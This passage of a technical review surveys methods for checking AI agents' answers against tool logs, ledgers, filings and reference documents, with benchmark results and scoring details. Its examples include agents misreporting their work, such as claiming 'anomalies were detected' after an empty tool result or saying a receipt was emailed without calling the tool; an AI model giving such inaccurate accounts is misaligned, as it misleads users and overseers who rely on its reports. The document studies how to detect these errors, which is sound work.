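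Errors depended mostly on the size of the table. Hoang gave the agent the first 5 to 100 rows of the same flight lists and asked the same question each time. The rewriting version's success rate fell from 83% at five rows to 6% at 100, while the deployed version was right in all 93 runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model, did better on long tables, but only half of its answers were right at 198 rows.

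Of 99 failed answers in the tests of table size, 96 listed real flights with essentially correct fields but had the wrong set of rows. In one conversation, the tool result had 74 flights and the agent listed 55. The user then asked for the afternoon flights, and the agent listed 45 when there were only 11. The checker should compare the full set of flight numbers before checking any other field, because verifying only the displayed rows would find almost nothing wrong.

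In 22 of the 26 turns where the deployed version failed, the model had written the wrong filter settings. The user then gets real flights that don't fit the request, and a checker that compares the answer with the filtered result will pass them. To catch this error, the checker has to compare the settings with the request.

Hoang works for AwardWise, the company that runs this agent, and the data cover only flights. The same filter code produced the deployed version's results and the correct answers for the test, so a fault in that code would have counted only against the version that rewrote the table.

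### Training a detector on tool results

Neither of these exact checks would catch "delivers before noon", because it doesn't describe an action or match a field the tool returned. A language model can judge whether the tool results support the claim, either by following a prompt or after training on labeled examples. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 48,741 examples for training and testing such detectors. Each example contains a conversation, a tool result and an answer with one of five labels.

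| Label | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The answer is faithful and complete | 21,587 |
| Answer mismatch | The answer contradicts the tool result | 4,898 |
| Overgeneration | The answer adds unsupported content | 9,827 |
| Undergeneration | The answer omits information the user needed | 5,977 |
| Missing tool | The answer refers to an action that no available tool can perform | 6,452 |

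The last label covers only some false action claims. Most of the artificial examples are offers, such as "Would you like me to book a restaurant?" from an agent with no booking tool. An agent that has an email tool but says "I've emailed you the receipt" without using it makes a different error. Checking the claim against the log is a better way to find that error.

The examples come from ToolACE, an existing collection of 11,300 conversations with tool calls. Ivanov and colleagues kept those with a complete exchange of question, call, result and answer, and had a language model fill in missing results and answers for some of the others. They then created errors in three ways:

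- **Edits by a language model.** A large open model changed values in a tool result so that the existing answer became wrong, or rewrote the answer to add or omit something.
- **Edits by a program.** A program replaced values in the tool result with values from other calls, or deleted fields that the answer mentioned. For missing-tool errors, a language model added a sentence about a tool the agent didn't have.
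- **Natural errors.** Four small open models answered 2,500 of the conversations. Two language models looked for errors in the 9,163 usable answers, and GPT-4o reviewed the cases where both found one, plus a sample of their disagreements.

An easy way to make labeled errors is to change the tool result instead of the answer. If a program changes an order's delivery date in the tool result from March 14 to March 12, a correct answer of "March 14" no longer matches, and the program can label exactly which words are wrong.

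Three language models checked the test examples, and the researchers kept the 11,606 that at least two of them confirmed. People then reviewed 500 examples and agreed with at least 90% of the labels in every class.

### Shortcuts in the training data

A detector trained on artificial errors may learn to recognize how the researchers made them. In an early version of ToolHACE, 99% of the missing-tool examples ended with a question beginning "Would you like". A detector could have found nearly all of them without checking the tool list. Ivanov and colleagues reworded these endings. They also added similar offers to correct examples, along with the tools needed for those offers, so a detector could no longer infer the label from the wording alone.

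Answer length was another clue, because answers with unsupported additions were longer than correct ones and answers with omissions were shorter. The researchers therefore created "twins" with the same answer but a different context. A twin for "Our courier delivers before noon" would add the courier's hours to the tool result, which makes the sentence correct. A twin for an omission would drop the back-ordered item from the tool result and adjust the question. A detector that looks only at the answer can't distinguish the twins.

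The researchers also removed training examples that came from the same conversations as test examples. But they don't report how well a detector performs when given only the answer, a result that would show whether other shortcuts remain.

### How well the detectors did

The detectors mark the exact span of words that is wrong. One type, based on the ModernBERT model, reads the whole exchange and labels each piece of the answer as supported or unsupported. It can't report omissions, because an omission leaves no words to mark. The other type generates text that gives the kind of error and the words that contain it.

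A marked span counts as right if it overlaps the true one closely enough. The measure is the number of characters the two spans share, divided by the number they cover together, and it must reach 0.75. If the wrong words are "March 16" and a detector marks "on March 16", the overlap is 8/11, or 0.73, and the span counts as a miss. The test then combines PPV and recall into one number, F1:

F1 = 2 × PPV × recall / (PPV + recall)

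The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The score for whole answers averages the scores for correct answers and the three kinds of error that have spans. Omissions have a separate score.

| Detector | Spans | Whole answers | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.79 | 64.95 | 57.18 |
| Kimi 2.6, prompted | 67.84 | 65.90 | 58.13 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on errors in document-based answers | 44.28 | 72.00 | 12.67 |
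| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on artificial errors from another tool-use collection | 47.26 | 55.96 | No score |
| ModernBERT-base, trained on ToolHACE | 65.51 | 94.60 | No score |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on ToolHACE | 78.95 | 95.40 | 93.26 |
| The same Qwen3.5-2B detector, Russian test | 73.77 | 46.55 | 0.84 |

Special training helped a small model beat much larger ones that had only a prompt. Adding five worked examples to the prompt changed the span scores by two points at most. The prompted models may also have lost points because their instructions told them to label invented facts as "missing tool", while the dataset's definitions put unsupported content under "overgeneration".

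The high scores apply to data very similar to the training data. The same model scored 39 points lower on whole answers when it was trained on the other tool-use collection, even though the errors in that collection were made with the same procedure. Only 14% of that collection's answers were correct, which may explain part of the gap. A company that trains a detector on ToolHACE and uses it with its own tools could see a similar drop.

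The Russian results were worse. The score for whole answers fell from 95.40 to 46.55, and the detector found almost no omissions. The span score stayed high because it counts only faulty answers whose error type the detector identified correctly. It excludes errors the detector missed and correct answers the detector flagged, so it doesn't measure how well the detector would work as an alarm.

The researchers don't report separate scores for natural errors either. They argue that the artificial errors are a reasonable substitute because the mix of error types is similar. But omissions made up 33% of the natural errors and 22% of the artificial ones. Even an identical mix wouldn't show that natural errors are equally easy to detect.

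### Finding the step where an error began

A wrong answer may result from a mistake several steps earlier. If a manager asks for March sales and the agent requests February's, every figure in the answer can match the log, but the date in the tool call is wrong and needs to be corrected.

AgentHallu defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer. The best score mentioned earlier, 41.1% compared with 8.7% for random guessing, came from a model that read the whole run at once. GPT-5 scored slightly higher, at 42.7%, when it received the run one step at a time and stopped at the first error it found. It scored 32.7% when it read the run in one pass, but the step-by-step method used more than three times as many tokens.

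Errors in tool use were the hardest to locate. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 19.4% of them, and GPT-5 found 4.9%, below the 7.2% for random guessing. In 32 of the 103 cases, the agent had failed to make a necessary call, so the log contained no faulty call. GPT-5's accuracy over all error types was also lower on long runs, falling from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of 11 or more.

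The human annotators had an easier time with the tool-use tasks, initially agreeing on the responsible step in 85.4% of them, compared with 77.9% of tasks overall. Unlike the tested models, they had the correct answers and model-written solutions to help them.

*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of agents that monitor simulated industrial equipment. Its dataset, Trajel, contains 225 runs by six model configurations. In one run, a tool for detecting anomalies in a cooling system returned an empty result, but another agent told the user that "anomalies were detected". An exact check could catch this by requiring a non-empty result before the agent reports a finding.

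People found hallucinations in 68.3% of the runs. A language-model judge caught 92.2% of these runs, and 79.7% of its flags were correct. But it flagged 36 of the 71 clean runs, a false-positive rate of 51%. Its F1 score was 0.855, while flagging every run would have scored 0.812. The judge's prompt included the expected answer, which a check on live traffic wouldn't have.

The judge was much worse at identifying what had gone wrong. Of the 141 runs that both it and the human reviewers flagged, it named exactly the same types of error as the reviewers in 82. It missed 15 of 19 logical errors and 10 of 13 references to things that didn't exist or hadn't happened. The judge was also prompted to give the location of each error, but Badave and colleagues don't report how often it was right.

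The human reviewers located 70 errors in the agents' actions, 58 in responses, 40 in reasoning and 11 in the observations that followed. Skipped or invented steps appeared mostly in actions, while factual errors were most common in responses. Checking only the final answer would therefore miss many errors where they first occur.

Badave and colleagues also trained three classifiers to detect hallucinated runs and measured them by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated run above a random clean one. The best classifier scored 0.689, where 0.5 is chance. A single yes-or-no rating of whether the run was clear and well justified scored 0.908. They suggest using such ratings to stop agents mid-run, but the evaluation software produces them only at the end of a run. A run with an invented result is also unlikely to be rated well justified, so the rating may largely duplicate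 the human verdict it is supposed to predict.

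## Comparing figures with reference records

The order report's average of $84.37 agrees with the log but not with the finance ledger, which has $79.10. A checker first has to find the ledger entry that describes the same thing as the agent's claim, which is usually harder than comparing the two numbers.

### Finding the right record

For the claim "Average order value in March was $84.37", the comparison has five steps.

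1. **Identify what the figure refers to.** The checker fills in the five parts of the figure's binding. The entity is the shop, the concept is average order value, the period is March 1 to March 31, the unit is US dollars per order and the scope is all orders. The sentence gives only some of this, so the checker takes the shop and the year from the manager's question or the arguments of the tool call.
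2. **Fetch the record valid at the stated date.** A ledger entry has two dates, the period it covers and the day finance recorded it. If the agent wrote its report on April 2, the checker needs March's average as the ledger stood that day, because a refund entered on April 10 would change it.
3. **Convert units.** The ledger may store cents, thousands of dollars or another currency. For a currency, the checker also needs the exchange rate for the right day.
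4. **Apply a tolerance.** The checker decides whether the remaining difference is small enough to ignore.
5. **Return a verdict.** The verdict is "match" or "conflict" if the checker found a single suitable record. It is "no record" if the ledger has no entry with this binding, or has several that fit equally well.

Checking the claim that the average was "up 6.2% on February" requires two records and a formula. If the ledger covers February, the checker calculates the change and compares it with 6.2%. It must also compare the direction, because a fall that the ledger stores as −2.3% would otherwise match "up 2.3%". In *NumTrace*, 20 of 350 correctly calculated changes went in the opposite direction to the reference.

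Searching the whole ledger for an entry of $84.37 would be a poor shortcut, because a large enough collection of numbers contains a match for almost any figure. Value matching in an agent's own files has the same problem.

### Choosing a tolerance

A practical tolerance has an absolute part *a* and a relative part *b*. A figure *x* matches a record *r* if

|*x* − *r*| ≤ max(*a*, *b* × |*r*|)

Python's `isclose` function combines the two parts in the same way, but calculates the relative part from the larger of the two numbers. The absolute part is for values near zero. If a ledger account holds $0.02 and the agent reports $0.03, the agent is off by 50% but only one cent.

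Suppose the shop sets *a* to $0.01 and *b* to 0.5%. Half a percent of $79.10 is $0.40, which is more than $0.01, so the checker accepts anything from $78.70 to $79.50. The agent's figure of $84.37 is $5.27, or 6.7%, too high, so the checker returns "conflict". The table shows the verdicts that other values of *b* would give for this figure, a sensibly rounded answer, and an average of $82.00 from another incomplete list of orders.

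| Relative part | Allowed difference | "About $79" | $82.00 | $84.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.01 | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict |
| 0.5% | $0.40 | Match | Conflict | Conflict |
| 5% | $3.96 | Match | Match | Conflict |
| 10% | $7.91 | Match | Match | Match |

The top row is too strict because it flags an answer that any manager would accept. XBRL, the standard companies use to tag numbers in their financial reports, had a similar problem. Its original rule for checking totals effectively required rounded figures to add up exactly, and XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1* describes the false inconsistencies that resulted. For example, if two items are each $1.4 million, a report in whole millions lists them as 1 and 1 with a total of 3. The newer rule in *Calculations 1.1* treats each rounded number as a range, as statcheck does.

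Figures preceded by words such as "about" also need a wider tolerance. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that checks answers against company filings and allows calculated figures to differ by up to 0.5%. Hedged wording such as "approximately" accounted for 52% of its false flags. The scorer in *NumTrace* doubles its tolerance when such a word precedes the figure.

Many real errors are small enough to pass a loose tolerance. When asked how much of ExxonMobil's debt was due within a year, GPT-6 Astra answered $4.89 billion, which covers only long-term debt. Another $63 million in bank loans brings the total to $4.955 billion. The answer is 1.3% too low, so it would pass the 5% tolerance that *ChartAgent* (2025) describes as standard in chart-reading tests. Small errors are also hard for trained detectors to catch. A detector built by Guo and colleagues found 90% of hallucinated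 claims overall, but only 71% of those with a value within 5% of the truth.

Some scoring methods are looser still. *RusFinChain* (2026) replaces the pass mark with a score that falls gradually from 1 as the error grows, which would give the order report's $84.37 about 0.92. *FinLFQA* (2025) allows a difference of 1% but also tries multiplying by factors such as 1,000 and a million. This helps when one figure is in dollars and the other in thousands, but it can let through an answer that is wrong by a factor of 1,000. Converting units from the binding, as in step 3, avoids that risk.

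Experiments don't point to a single best tolerance. *FinChain* (2025) measured how closely automatic scores for financial calculations agreed with expert ratings. The correlation was 0.64 at a tolerance of 5% and between 0.59 and 0.61 at every other setting from 1% to 75%. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), one model ranked second of 12 when answers had to match exactly, fourth with a tolerance of 0.1% and seventh with 1%. It makes more sense to set the tolerance separately for each kind of figure. A count should match exactly, since a 0.5% tolerance on 1,240 orders would accept a count that is six orders short.

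### Checking answers against tagged filings

US companies tag each number in their financial statements with a concept, a period and a unit, which makes these statements convenient reference data. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes a checker that uses them. A language model reads the question and proposes a metric, a period, a unit and a formula. Ordinary code then looks up each input among the tagged facts and, in most cases, uses the filed value even if the model read a different number in the text. The formula has to come from the question, the filing or a list of documented definitions. A solver calculates the result and compares it with the agent's answer, allowing for rounding in the filing. If the checker can't establish an input or the formula, it abstains.

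Hall and colleagues tested the checker on six models' answers to three sets of questions, and it never accepted an answer known to be wrong. Their main set favors the checker, because its 600 questions and reference answers come from the same calculation rules in the filings that the checker uses. The checker abstained more often on the other two sets, which come from existing benchmarks. On GPT-5.5's answers, it abstained on 20 of 67 questions in one set and 80 of 403 in the other.

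The rejections were less reliable. GPT-5.5 answered 597 of the 600 questions correctly. The checker rejected 40 of its answers, but 37 of these were correct, for a PPV of 8%. With Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker model, 87% of the rejections were right because most of the answers were wrong. The checker still rejected 73 of the 108 correct answers on which it gave a verdict.

Some of these false flags were binding errors by the checker. It compared a correct answer for fiscal 2025 with figures for fiscal 2026, and it mistook the value of property after depreciation for the value before depreciation. In other cases the filing and the answer used opposite signs for the same amount. A tolerance can't fix errors like these, because the two numbers describe different things.

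### Right number, wrong account

*NumTrace* measures how often agents make the same kind of mistake. It has 540 questions about a frozen collection of 2,163 documents, almost all of them filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Of the questions, 120 are about financial statements and 200 about pay that executives have earned but not yet received. The other 220 are about Form 13F, on which large investment managers report their shareholdings.

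The meaning of a number on Form 13F depends on rules that don't appear next to it. Values in reports filed before January 3, 2023, are in thousands of dollars, and later ones are in dollars. An amendment may replace the earlier rows or add to them. A group's total includes rows from affiliated managers that file their own reports, but only if the filings link those rows to the group.

A fixed scorer extracts each number from an agent's report, finds the source the agent cited and gives three verdicts.

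- **Value:** the digits match the cited source, or the agent's arithmetic is correct. The scorer ignores factors of 1,000 here, so an error of scale counts against the binding.
- **Binding:** the number refers to the entity, concept, period, unit and scope that the agent gave it.
- **Support:** the source is an authoritative filing that no later version has replaced, and it backs both the number and its binding.

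A claim that passes on value but fails on binding is a "right number, wrong account" (RNWA) error. Let *N* be the number of scored claims, and let *Vᵢ* and *Bᵢ* be 1 if claim *i* passes on value and binding and 0 if it fails. The RNWA rate is

*r* = (1/*N*) Σ *Vᵢ*(1 − *Bᵢ*)

Each term is 1 only when the value is right and the binding is wrong. The two overall pass rates are not enough to calculate the RNWA rate, *r*. Suppose 90 of 100 claims pass on value and 90 pass on binding. If the same ten claims fail both checks, *r* is zero. If ten fail only on value and ten others fail only on binding, *r* is 10%. The scorer therefore has to keep both verdicts for every claim.

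One question was how many shares of the game publisher Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. The group held 2,854,645 shares, reported by three managers, and one manager's report had a row with 256 shares. The agent copied the figure from that row correctly, so the claim passed on value. It failed on binding because the entity and scope were wrong, and on support because one manager's row isn't enough evidence for a claim about the whole group.

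Comparing 256 with a record of the group's holding would return "conflict" at any reasonable tolerance, but it would not show whether the agent had invented the number, miscopied it or taken it from the wrong row. The separate verdicts show that the agent read the row correctly but still had to add the other managers' shares.

Comparing only the values can also miss an RNWA error. Of 374 such errors with a numerical reference value, the agent's figure differed from that value in 337 (90%). In the other 37 the two matched, usually because the agent had used the wrong year and the number hadn't changed. One agent, asked about Apple's limit on deferred pay in fiscal 2022, took the 50% figure from the fiscal 2024 proxy statement. The answer was correct only because the limit was also 50% in fiscal 2022.

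### Results for three agents

The researchers tested three models, each inside the same four-step process of retrieving passages, extracting facts, calculating and writing a report.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored claims | 1,454 | 1,347 | 1,568 |
| Passed on value | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Passed on binding | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |
| Passed on support | 92.4% | 93.2% | 78.1% |
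| RNWA rate | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| RNWA errors as a share of failing claims | 82% | 77% | 68% |
| Passed on binding, group holdings only | 48.5% | 41.9% | 43.0% |

The agents rarely miscopied a number, and most of their failing claims were RNWA errors. However, that category is broad enough to include correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, which many people would call a wrong answer. Excluding claims that failed only because a correctly calculated result differed from the reference lowers the shares in the sixth row to 72%, 62% and 54%.

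Questions about group holdings made up 11% of the benchmark but accounted for 172 of the 394 RNWA errors. In half of these, the agent gave one manager's own position as the group's total. On questions about a single manager's position, 88% to 100% of claims passed on binding, so the agents could read the form but had trouble deciding which rows belonged together. The group results come from only nine groups, and the exact percentages are uncertain.

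The table is not a ranking, because the models differed in how often they declined to give a figure and in what share of their claims was scored. Claude and GPT-6 Astra declined to give about 17% to 18% of the requested figures, while DeepSeek declined 3%. The scorer left 37% of Claude's written claims unscored, compared with 4% of GPT-6 Astra's and 21% of DeepSeek's, mostly because the cited passage contained no number it could use as a reference.

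Each agent could send up to six search queries and received five passages for each. In a separate test, standard queries retrieved all the necessary passages within these limits for 57% of questions, but for only 10% of those about a manager's three largest holdings. An agent that never receives the other managers' rows can't add them up, although it could tell the user that its total may be incomplete. Some of the agents' errors on Form 13F questions therefore come from the search setup, and agents that can browse the filings might make fewer.

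### An expert's check of the scorer

A financial analyst with seven years' experience compared 360 of the agents' claims with the original filings. The analyst also saw labels from two language models, which may have influenced some judgments. After weighting the sample to represent all scored claims, the researchers estimate that 88.0% had the right binding, while the scorer passed 90.6%.

The scorer made errors in both directions, which the small gap doesn't show. About 20% of its binding failures were correct claims, and about 5% of its passes were wrong. If a binding failure counts as a flag, the PPV is about 80%, but recall is only about 63% because the scorer passed far more claims than it failed.

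Most of the value failures the scorer reported were false alarms, because the agents rarely miscopied a number. The analyst judged that the agent's claim was correct in 26 of the 31 sampled failures. On group holdings, the scorer was too lenient. Of the 14 claims it passed on binding, 11 were wrong, so the agents' true results on those questions are probably even worse than the table shows.

An earlier version of the scorer was much less accurate. The researchers examined 224 of the failures it had reported for Claude and found that 172 were the scorer's mistakes. After they fixed the code, Claude's pass rate on binding rose from 70.8% to 93.8% on the same answers. A company that builds such a checker should expect to spend time finding and fixing such errors before it trusts the flags.

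### When the record is wrong

A conflict may also come from a fault in the reference data, such as a late update. If finance needs several days to enter the last orders of March, an agent that reads the live order system on April 1 could report the correct figure while the ledger is still incomplete. The checker can avoid wrongly flagging that figure by returning "no record" until finance has closed the month.

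Companies also restate published figures, which leaves two official values for the same period. Restated figures caused 31% of the false flags in the study by Guo and colleagues. When their system corrects an answer, it uses the most recent filing and notes the conflict. This is a sensible default, but it gives the wrong result if the user wants the figure the company originally reported. *NumTrace* has no questions about quarters with restated earnings per share, so it doesn't test how well agents or checkers handle them.

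Rules used as references can also go out of date. In July 2024, India raised its tax on long-term gains from shares from 10% to 12.5% and increased the tax-free allowance. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, asked agents about an investor who owed 26,145 rupees under the new rule but would have owed 23,516 under the old one. When GPT-4.1 had a tool that still used the old rule, it repeated the tool's result in all five runs. A checker that used the same tool as its reference would have accepted all five wrong answers and flagged the correct figure as an error.

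A missing reference entry justifies reporting a conflict only when the filing shows that the company had nothing to report. This is true of 84 of the requested or supporting values in *NumTrace*, so an agent that gives a number for any of them is wrong. For 26 others, the researchers' rules found no value, but the company may have disclosed one in a place the rules didn't cover.

Some reference records are wrong. XBRL US notes that the calculations in many financial reports are inconsistent, for instance because a company has reported an incomplete period. *FinAuditing* (2025) tests whether language models can extract a reported value and recalculate it from related figures in the same filing. A checker can do the same before it relies on a record. If the ledger shows sales of $98,084 from 1,240 orders, its average of $79.10 is at least consistent with those entries. If the three numbers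 are inconsistent, the checker should withhold its verdict.

Other conflicts come from differing definitions. Over the same three years, one Indian mutual fund returned 14.72% a year to investors who bought it directly and 13.97% to those who bought it through a distributor, because the fees differ. Either figure is a correct answer to "What are the returns of this fund?", but a checker that stores only one will flag the other.

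Vague field names cause similar trouble. Yadav and colleagues gave models a record with a field called `growth`, which contained a month's change in a fund category's assets. GPT-4.1 reported it as new money invested, which was actually about a third as large. The researchers then had GPT-6.1 Sol judge answers to similar questions. It identified 23 of 44 mislabeled figures when given only the data, and 40 when also given a short description of what each field measures. Its false alarms rose only from 15 to 17 of 61 acceptable answers. It still passed 42 of 52 answers in which the model had chosen one meaning of a vague question without telling the user.

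### The choices behind the reference values

Anyone who builds reference data has to make choices like these. *NumTrace* lists 216 rules that affect its reference values, and only 22 of them follow an external authority, such as the SEC's instructions for Form 13F. The other 194 are the researchers' own decisions, and other reasonable decisions would change some of the values. For example, in nine of the 12 questions about long-term debt, the reference value includes the part due within a year, although the XBRL definition doesn't state that it should.

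Reference values can be doubtful even when they follow an official rule. In 13 cases, share prices suggested that a manager had reported its holdings in a different unit from the one the SEC required on that date. The reference values assume the manager used the required unit, so an agent that noticed the discrepancy and corrected it would fail the comparison.

To test the reference values, the researchers gave the written rules to a programmer who had no access to their code or answers. The programmer wrote a new implementation and ran it on 110 sampled questions. The two versions agreed on 443 of 444 values and differed only in the spelling of a name. This is good evidence that the rules are clear enough for someone else to follow and that the original code implements them correctly.

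The agreement between the two programs doesn't show that the rules are a correct reading of the filings, because both programs followed the same rules. For example, if it is a mistake to include short-term maturities in long-term debt, both programs made it.

Another financial analyst's review of 853 values from an early version of the benchmark gives more direct evidence on interpretation. The analyst found that 96.1% were correct, or 99.2% when judging only the number and not what it referred to, so most of the errors were in the descriptions attached to the numbers. The researchers fixed the errors the analyst found but don't report a second review of the corrected data.

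The researchers also scored the agents under a stricter standard that accepted only the main reference value, not the listed alternatives. Binding pass rates changed by no more than half a percentage point, so accepting the listed alternatives barely affected the results. But most of the 194 choices have no listed alternative, and this comparison can't show how much those choices matter.

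## Comparing statements in prose with reference documents

A checker can compare a figure such as March's average order value with a single ledger entry. The evidence for a statement about a returns policy or a historical event is a passage somewhere in a collection of documents, often worded differently from the statement. The checker has to find that passage and decide whether it supports the statement. Language models usually do most of this checking.

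Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent, "Can I return the desk lamp I bought in the sale?" The agent answers, "Returns are easy. You can send it back within 30 days, we pay the postage, and the refund reaches your card within five working days." The postage and refund details are right, but the limit for sale items is 14 days. The check compares the answer with the reference documents, here the shop's policy pages, in five steps.

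1. **Split the answer into claims.** A language model turns the sentence into four short statements, about ease, the time limit, the postage and the refund.
2. **Restore missing context.** The model replaces "it" with "a desk lamp bought in the sale", which it takes from the customer's question.
3. **Drop what can't be checked.** "Returns are easy" is an opinion, so the model removes it.
4. **Retrieve passages.** For each remaining claim, a search program ranks the passages in the policy pages by shared words, similar embeddings or both, and keeps the best few.
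5. **Judge each claim.** A language model reads the claim with its passages and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "not found".

| Claim | Best passage retrieved | Verdict | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer can return a desk lamp bought in the sale within 30 days | "Customers may return sale items within 14 days" | Contradicted | False |
| The shop pays the return postage for the lamp | "Return postage is free on every order" | Supported | True |
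| The refund for the lamp reaches the customer's card within five working days | Nothing relevant | Not found | True |

The payments page covers the refund: "We credit the original payment method within five business days." The search missed this passage because it shares few words with the claim. A checker with only two verdicts, "supported" and "unsupported", would have flagged the claim even though it is true.

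The second step matters just as much because, without the words "bought in the sale", the search might return the general policy, which allows 30 days, and the checker would accept the one wrong fact.

Sewon Min and colleagues introduced this approach in *FActScore* (2023), which scores an answer by the share of its "atomic facts" (short statements with one piece of information each) that a chosen source supports. The lamp answer would score 1/3 because the source supports only one of its three facts, although two are true. The score ignores omissions, so a very short answer can score well. *OpenFActScore* (2025) notes that the method also assumes the source never contradicts itself. Three well-known successors followed in 2024. SAFE restores missing context and looks for evidence with repeated Google searches, while VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. MiniCheck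 is a small model trained only for the last step, deciding whether a document supports a statement.

### Splitting sentences into claims

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, compared four methods of splitting text into claims, using 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. Their own method, Claimify, extracts nothing from a sentence if the context doesn't settle its meaning. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that AI advanced both fields at each company or only one at each.

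| Method | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable details captured | Uncheckable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD (2024) | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore rarely distorted the text but dropped 44% of the checkable details, and later steps cannot flag the details it dropped. SAFE and DnD kept most of the opinions and other uncheckable material, which later steps will probably label "not found".

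Metropolitansky and Larson also tested whether missing context changes the verdict. They checked each claim twice with Google Search, once as extracted and once with all available context added. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13% of claims, depending on the method.

GPT-4o did the splitting and most of the scoring, and the researchers designed both the test and the winning method. On other texts, *TriQua* (2026) found VeriScore best at restoring context but weaker at staying faithful to the source, so these rankings don't hold everywhere.

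Manual checks of split claims have mostly found small faults. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports one unfaithful claim among 410, and 13 that a reader couldn't understand out of context. In *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, 11 of 120 splits had faults, about half of them slight changes of meaning. Correcting the faults changed the scores by an average of only 0.006 over the whole sample.

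Splitting a statement into too few claims can hide errors. According to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), verifiers tended to accept a claim that combined several facts when the evidence supported only some of them. If the splitter had left the lamp's time limit and postage in one claim, the verifier might have accepted both based on the passage about free postage.

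### Missing evidence and misread evidence

A checker can return "not found" because the search failed or because the model didn't use what the search returned. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two causes using 293 claims from three public datasets. FEVER and FEVER 2.0 contain claims about Wikipedia articles, and AVeriTeC contains real-world claims with evidence from the web. Qwen 3.5, a small model with 9 billion parameters, judged each claim using up to eight passages.

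The researchers first used small collections that held only the evidence human annotators had selected. A single search returned all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, but the checker still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong. It answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that annotators had labeled true or false, even though it had all the evidence for 33 of them.

In 15 of the 33 cases, the model gave no verdict. It often required an explicit statement where the annotators had accepted an inference. For example, it didn't treat a passage calling a film science fiction as evidence against the claim that it was a horror film. In the other 18 cases, the model gave a verdict, but fixed rules in the software replaced it with "not enough information". One rule required extra proof for reported speech, and the software applied it to the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" because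 it mistook "states" for a verb.

The researchers then repeated the test with the full collections, which included 20.8 million Wikipedia passages.

| Dataset | Accuracy with selected evidence | Accuracy with full collection |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81% | 62% |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74% | 57% |
| AVeriTeC | 65% | 36% |

The share of Wikipedia claims for which the model received complete evidence fell from 99% with the small collections to 85% with the full one. But most of the additional errors were on the 65 claims annotators had labeled "not enough information". The checker got 49 of these right with the small collections and 14 with the full one. The full collection contained pages on the right subjects, and the model called 48 of the claims supported or refuted. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether Wikipedia settled any of these claims, so some of the labels may be wrong.

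More searching didn't improve accuracy. An agent that chose its own searches made about nine model calls per claim, while the simple checker made one. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent was right 54.2% of the time and the simple checker 55.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A larger model didn't reliably help either. Ten models judged 215 claims, each labelled true or false, using the same passages. Depending on the model, 8% to 38% of the claims were judged "not enough information", and the 9-billion-parameter model had the lowest share. Nobody checked whether the passages were sufficient to judge the claims, so some models may have been right to decline.

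### Claims in research reports

Checkers designed for simple facts do badly on long technical reports. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested several, all using GPT-4.1, on 621 claims from 15 reports by AI research agents. It counted both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Checker | Supported claims flagged | Unsupported claims flagged | Share of flags that are right (PPV) |
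|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 59% | 80% | 46% |
| VeriScore | 63% | 77% | 44% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 49% | 61% | 44% |
| GPT-Researcher | 1% | 22% | 93% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 12% | 76% | 80% |

The first three checkers read short excerpts from search results and often default to "unsupported" when the search fails, so more than half of their flags were on supported claims. GPT-Researcher, a research agent that the team turned into a checker, rarely flagged a supported claim. However, it missed most of the unsupported ones because it accepted passages that were on the same topic but didn't support the claim.

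DeepFact-Eval, the team's own checker, summarizes whole documents and runs follow-up queries about details the summaries left out. It costs $1.16 per claim, or about $46 for a report with 40 claims. Judging ten related claims together reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy from 83% to 76%.

The labels may favor DeepFact-Eval, because human experts revised them over three rounds after reading an AI checker's arguments, and in two of those rounds the checker was a version of DeepFact-Eval. But the experts did need help, since specialists working alone were right on only 60.8% of 143 hidden claims with known answers, compared with 90.9% after the three rounds.

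Other test sets have faulty labels too. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 test sets and found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous cases. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases moved MiniCheck from second place to fifth, behind larger models it had appeared to beat. Small differences between checkers on uncorrected data are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

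### Verifiers that rely on memory

A verifier can also judge a claim from what it learned in training instead of from the passages. Seo and colleagues give an example in which a model accepted a statement based on the fact that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. The fact was correct, but it wasn't in the document, so the verdict "supported" wasn't based on the document alone. If what a model learned is out of date, it could also reject a claim that the documents support. Developers can test for this by removing the passages. If the verifier still answers "supported", it isn't relying on them.

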